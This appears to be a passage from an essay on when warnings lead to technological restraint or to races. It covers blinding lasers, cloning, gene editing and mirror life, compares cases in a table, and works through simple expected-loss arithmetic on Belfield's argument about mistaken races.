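The ban on blinding lasers came before armies had used them widely. By 1995 the US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser, and a Chinese state company was offering another for export. The International Committee of the Red Cross had campaigned for years against weapons meant to blind people permanently. The Pentagon cancelled its rifle laser that autumn, and in October governments agreed to a protocol banning such weapons. It took effect in 1998. The protocol still allows lasers that dazzle people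 temporarily, measure distances or destroy equipment, so armies gave up very little.

### Cloning and edited embryos

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult sheep's cell. Within about a week President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning, and a group of European countries signed a ban in January 1998. The United States still has no federal law against cloning people. Nobody has shown that a cloned person exists, although scientists in Shanghai announced cloned monkeys in 2018. The restraint applies only to births. Britain has allowed scientists to clone human embryos for research since 2001, and an American team took stem cells from such embryos in 2013.

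Scientists did less well at preventing *heritable gene editing*, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants can inherit. At an international summit in December 2015, the organisers said it would be irresponsible to go ahead before the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, and a third child with edited DNA was born the next year. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Scientists have reported no other such births, but an American start-up raised about $30 million in 2025 for research on editing embryos.

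### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Living things build proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and their main sugars are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise germs largely by shape and might miss it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria probably could not infect it. But it would find fewer nutrients it could use.

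In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create a mirror organism without strong evidence that it would be safe, and they published a 299-page technical report alongside the warning. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had once regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal, but their own analysis changed their minds. They thought the ability to make one was at least a decade away.

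Other scientists have largely agreed with those who warned against making mirror organisms. Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, who have defended gain-of-function research, concluded in June 2026 that making them did not meet their criteria for acceptable experiments. In *More tedium to call out*, Wain-Hobson approves of this conclusion but argues that the same criteria should have ruled out the ferret experiments. Scientific advisers to the UN Secretary-General warned in 2026 that mirror life could have catastrophic consequences, according to the Russian-language KZ24 article *Опасность зеркальной жизни*.

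The firmest result so far is the July 2026 US ban on federal funding for making mirror organisms. The government also requires institutions that receive federal life-science funding to report any research of the banned kinds funded by others.

The warning could still draw the attention of people who would misuse mirror life. RAND's July 2026 strategy, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, mentions people who might build it because they think they could control it as a weapon. RAND nevertheless rejects secrecy as unworkable, because the materials and skills are available around the world. It also wants the United States to work with China from the start, since an agreement among allies alone might provoke a race.

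It is too early to call this warning a success, because nobody could have made a mirror bacterium by 2026 anyway. The real test will come if a laboratory gets close to making one. So far, scientists have given up a distant goal and can still make useful mirror-image molecules for drugs.

### What the cases have in common

The table compares these cases with the main episodes in which a warning may have sped up a technology's development. Many of the entries are judgements.

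| Episode | Kind of warning | Belief in a near rival | Expected gain | Capable actors | Ability to verify | Substitutes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1939–45 | Hazard and rival | Yes, Germany | Very large, military | A few states | Poor | None | Built |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–52 | Hazard and rival | Yes, Soviet Union | Large, military | Two states | Good for tests, poor for research | Fission bombs | Built about three years sooner |
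| Missile gap, 1957–61 | Rival | Yes, Soviet Union | Large, military | Two states | Poor before satellites | Bombers | Large force two or three years sooner |
| Soviet germ weapons, 1971 | Rival | Claimed, United States | Uncertain, military | Several states | Very poor | Nuclear weapons | Expanded |
| Enhanced pathogens, 2005–12 | Hazard | No | Modest, medical | Many laboratories | Poor | Safer experiments | Made sooner, later restricted |
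| Secret software flaws, 1997–2026 | Hazard and rival | Yes, several states | Large, intelligence | Many | Very poor | Other spying | Agencies kept some |
| OpenAI, 2015 | Hazard and rival | Yes, Google | Very large, commercial | A few companies | Poor | None | New competitor |
| Test ban, 1963 | Hazard | Yes, on both sides | Large, military | Four states | Good above ground | Underground tests | Partial ban |
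| American germ weapons, 1969 | Hazard | Yes, Soviet Union | Small, military | Several states | Very poor | Nuclear weapons | Given up |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Hazard | Other laboratories | Very large, scientific and commercial | Many laboratories | Poor | None | Short pause, then rules |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Hazard | Yes, China | Small, military | Several states | Poor | Other weapons | Banned before wide use |
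| Human cloning, from 1997 | Hazard | Fringe groups | Small, medical | Many laboratories | Poor before birth | Fertility treatment | No confirmed births |
| Heritable gene editing, from 2015 | Hazard | Other laboratories | Moderate, medical | Many laboratories | Poor before birth | Embryo testing | Three known births |
| Mirror life, from 2024 | Hazard | No | Small, scientific | None yet | Poor | Mirror molecules | Not attempted, no American federal money |

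All the cases of restraint began with warnings about the technology's dangers, since the natural response to a warning about a rival is to hurry. But warnings about danger often fail to produce restraint. Oppenheimer's committee warned about the hydrogen bomb in 1949, but Truman ordered work on it to continue.

Whether a warning led to restraint seems to have depended more on how badly a rival's success would hurt than on whether people believed they had a rival. The Americans accepted limits in 1963 and 1969 despite having Soviet rivals, and in 1995 despite having a Chinese one. The ferret experiments went ahead although nobody was racing to make a more contagious bird flu as a weapon. The harm expected from a rival's success helps to explain why Nixon gave up germ weapons without a Soviet promise to do the same, while Truman went ahead with the hydrogen bomb.

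Of the conditions for restraint, a small expected gain fits the cases best. Armies could do without blinding lasers, and hardly anyone needs human cloning. Recombinant DNA is an exception, since scientists expected enormous benefits from it, but they gave up only seven months of certain experiments. The test ban is also an exception, but the three governments could move their tests underground. A small expected gain also didn't always lead to restraint, since governments paid for work on enhanced pathogens even though its benefits were modest and disputed.

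Substitutes were available in nearly every case of lasting restraint. They make a technology easier to give up, but they don't guarantee restraint. Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb even though the United States already had powerful fission bombs.

Verification mattered most for the test ban, whose limits closely followed what each side could detect. Neither Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons nor the pause on recombinant DNA research depended on it. The Biological Weapons Convention shows the danger of going without verification, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and cheated. Countries and laboratories can manage without verification when cheating by others would do them little harm.

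The number of capable actors ought to matter a great deal. If each of ten laboratories has a 1% chance of breaking a ban in a given year, and they act independently, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%.

If each of a hundred laboratories independently had a 1% chance of defying a warning, the chance that at least one would do so is 63%. Yet human cloning has apparently produced no births, though many laboratories could attempt it, while the atomic bomb was built despite having only a few possible builders. Laboratories in one profession don't decide independently, because they share funders, journals and a fear of disgrace. The harm that one defector can do also varies. He Jiankui's editing of human embryos put three children at risk, and his punishment may have discouraged others, whereas a single mirror bacterium might be enough to cause widespread harm.

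These comparisons can suggest explanations but not prove them. Even if each of the six conditions were a yes or no, there would be 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and the table has only 14 cases.

### Technologies that nobody pursued

Some researchers have tried to collect many more examples of restraint. *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* (Maas, 2022) argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the weapons that governments built, while the abandoned ones get little attention. Its examples include most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb with the explosive force of 10 billion tons of TNT, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

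Maas later counted about 160 candidates on his list, many of which still needed investigation. Some look more like failure than restraint. He includes DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which the agency cut back after disappointing results. He also attributes the decline of electric cars in the early twentieth century to a preference for petrol cars, which were seen as more masculine, but electric cars also had heavy batteries and a short range. He acknowledges that motives are hard to separate and that some projects ended because of cost or bureaucratic quarrels.

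Maas concludes that people should be slightly less pessimistic about restraint, but he does not claim that restraint would be wise or easy for AI. Past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop with no profit along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. Maas thinks these conditions are weaker or absent for AI.

The research group AI Impacts uses a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A case counts only if someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. Nixon's decision would probably fail this test, because his advisers saw little to gain from germ weapons. By October 2023 the group had investigated three cases. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists human genetic engineering only as a plausible case that it had not studied.

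Rick Korzekwa draws lessons from the three cases in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*:

- *Geoengineering* here means scattering particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. It might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of the cost, but scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments.
- Several countries have banned nuclear power or made it very expensive through safety rules.
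- In *challenge trials*, doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until several vaccines had been approved.

Korzekwa concludes that social norms can hold back valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce them. Regulators get blamed for approving something harmful but get little blame for blocking something useful, so they lean towards caution. He also thinks that scientists have the most influence early on, and that they can either restrain or encourage a technology. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years.

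Limits on use can also slow development, because builders normally learn from experience. Suppose costs fall by 20% each time total production doubles. After three doublings, a product costs 0.8³ ≈ 51% of its original price, but if a ban stops production after one doubling, the product still costs 80%. This helps explain why nuclear power stayed expensive after regulations and protests reduced construction from about 1970.

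Korzekwa mainly questions who was really tempted. Cleaner air from nuclear power benefits everyone a little, so no company can collect most of its value. An earlier vaccine would have saved many lives but not necessarily earned its maker much more. If nobody could capture most of the gain, these cases are weaker evidence that people resisted temptation than the total benefits suggest. AI companies, by contrast, can charge their customers directly.

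### What two mistaken races can prove

Belfield draws the opposite lesson from technologies that people perhaps should have resisted. In *Are you really in a race?* he defines a sprint as a project whose peak spending reaches about 0.4% of national output, which for American AI would have been about $84 billion a year in 2022. Citing the atomic bomb and the missile gap, he argues that experts should be "highly confident" that a rival is sprinting before they support a sprint of their own. They could look for researchers who suddenly stop publishing, track computer chips and government spending, or use spies. He also advises experts to be suspicious when officials keep the evidence for a race secret, and to keep their own power to refuse.

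Christian Ruhl objected that this relies on hindsight. Belfield replied that the early decisions were defensible but that better information would still have helped in both 1942 and 1957.

A simple calculation shows how much of Belfield's advice still holds despite Ruhl's objection. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a rival is racing. Sprinting brings a loss of 10 units and removes the danger, while failing to respond to a real race brings a loss of 100. Without more information, a government should sprint, because 10 is less than the expected loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30 from not sprinting. If it could first find out whether the rival was racing, it would sprint only when necessary, for an average loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3. The information would therefore reduce its expected loss by 7 units.

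If waiting for the check creates a 10% chance of losing a real race, the expected loss from the delay is 0.3 × 0.1 × 100 = 3, so waiting is worthwhile. If the chance is 30%, the expected loss is 9, and the government should start at once and check while it works. Ruhl's argument for starting early and Belfield's for continuing to check can therefore both be right.

Belfield's demand for high confidence is harder to defend with these numbers, since a 30% chance of a real race was enough to justify a sprint. It makes more sense when sprinting is dangerous. If the risk of an accident raised the expected loss from sprinting to 40, a government would need to think a real race at least 40% likely. That argument depends on how dangerous the technology is, not on the history of mistaken races.

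Stefan Schubert objected to Belfield's choice of cases. Belfield studied two races in which people overestimated a rival. He mentioned contrary examples only briefly, such as the American estimate that the Soviet Union would build its first atomic bomb years later than it did, and they did not affect his conclusions. Schubert suggested looking at all the relevant cases to find out whether people generally overestimate their enemies.

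Belfield agreed that two cases chosen for their outcome, and drawn mostly from two books, could not establish a general pattern. He said he had meant to give a general audience, perhaps machine learning researchers who knew little history, a memorable story that would make them stop and check. That answer is fair but limited, because a single example can show that a mistake is possible but not how likely it is. Belfield suspected that overestimates are more common, because people are afraid and arms makers profit from alarm, but he called this an open question.

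If governments received 100 warnings about rivals, half of them accurate, and acted on 60% of each kind, they would enter 30 races because of accurate warnings and 30 because of false ones. They would ignore 20 accurate warnings and 20 false ones. A historian looking for needless races would find 30 examples, and one looking for countries caught unprepared would find 20. Hardly anyone writes about false alarms that governments sensibly ignored. Both historians' examples would be true, but neither could work out from them how often warnings are right.

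Collections of cases of restraint can also be skewed by how the cases were chosen. AI Impacts found candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature, and then chose promising ones. This is a reasonable way to learn how restraint happens, but it cannot show how often restraint succeeds. Maas's point about forgotten projects suggests that there may be more cases of restraint than he lists, but failed attempts also go unrecorded when nobody in power listens.

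An unbiased study would have to start from warnings instead of outcomes. Researchers could, for example, draw a random sample of American intelligence estimates of foreign weapons programmes from 1946 to 1991. For each one they would record what the analysts claimed, how confident they were and what the government did, before looking up what the rival was really doing. They would need a similar sample of hazard warnings, including those that officials ignored. They would also have to count countries that considered a technology and did nothing, as Belfield does when he points out that Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all judged an atomic bomb too costly during the war.

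Even then the sample would have gaps, because governments keep some files secret and the most sensitive programmes are probably the hardest to study. The cases also influence one another. Soviet leaders learned from the American bomb, and the biologists at Asilomar knew what had happened to the physicists, so 100 warnings would provide much less evidence than 100 independent experiments.
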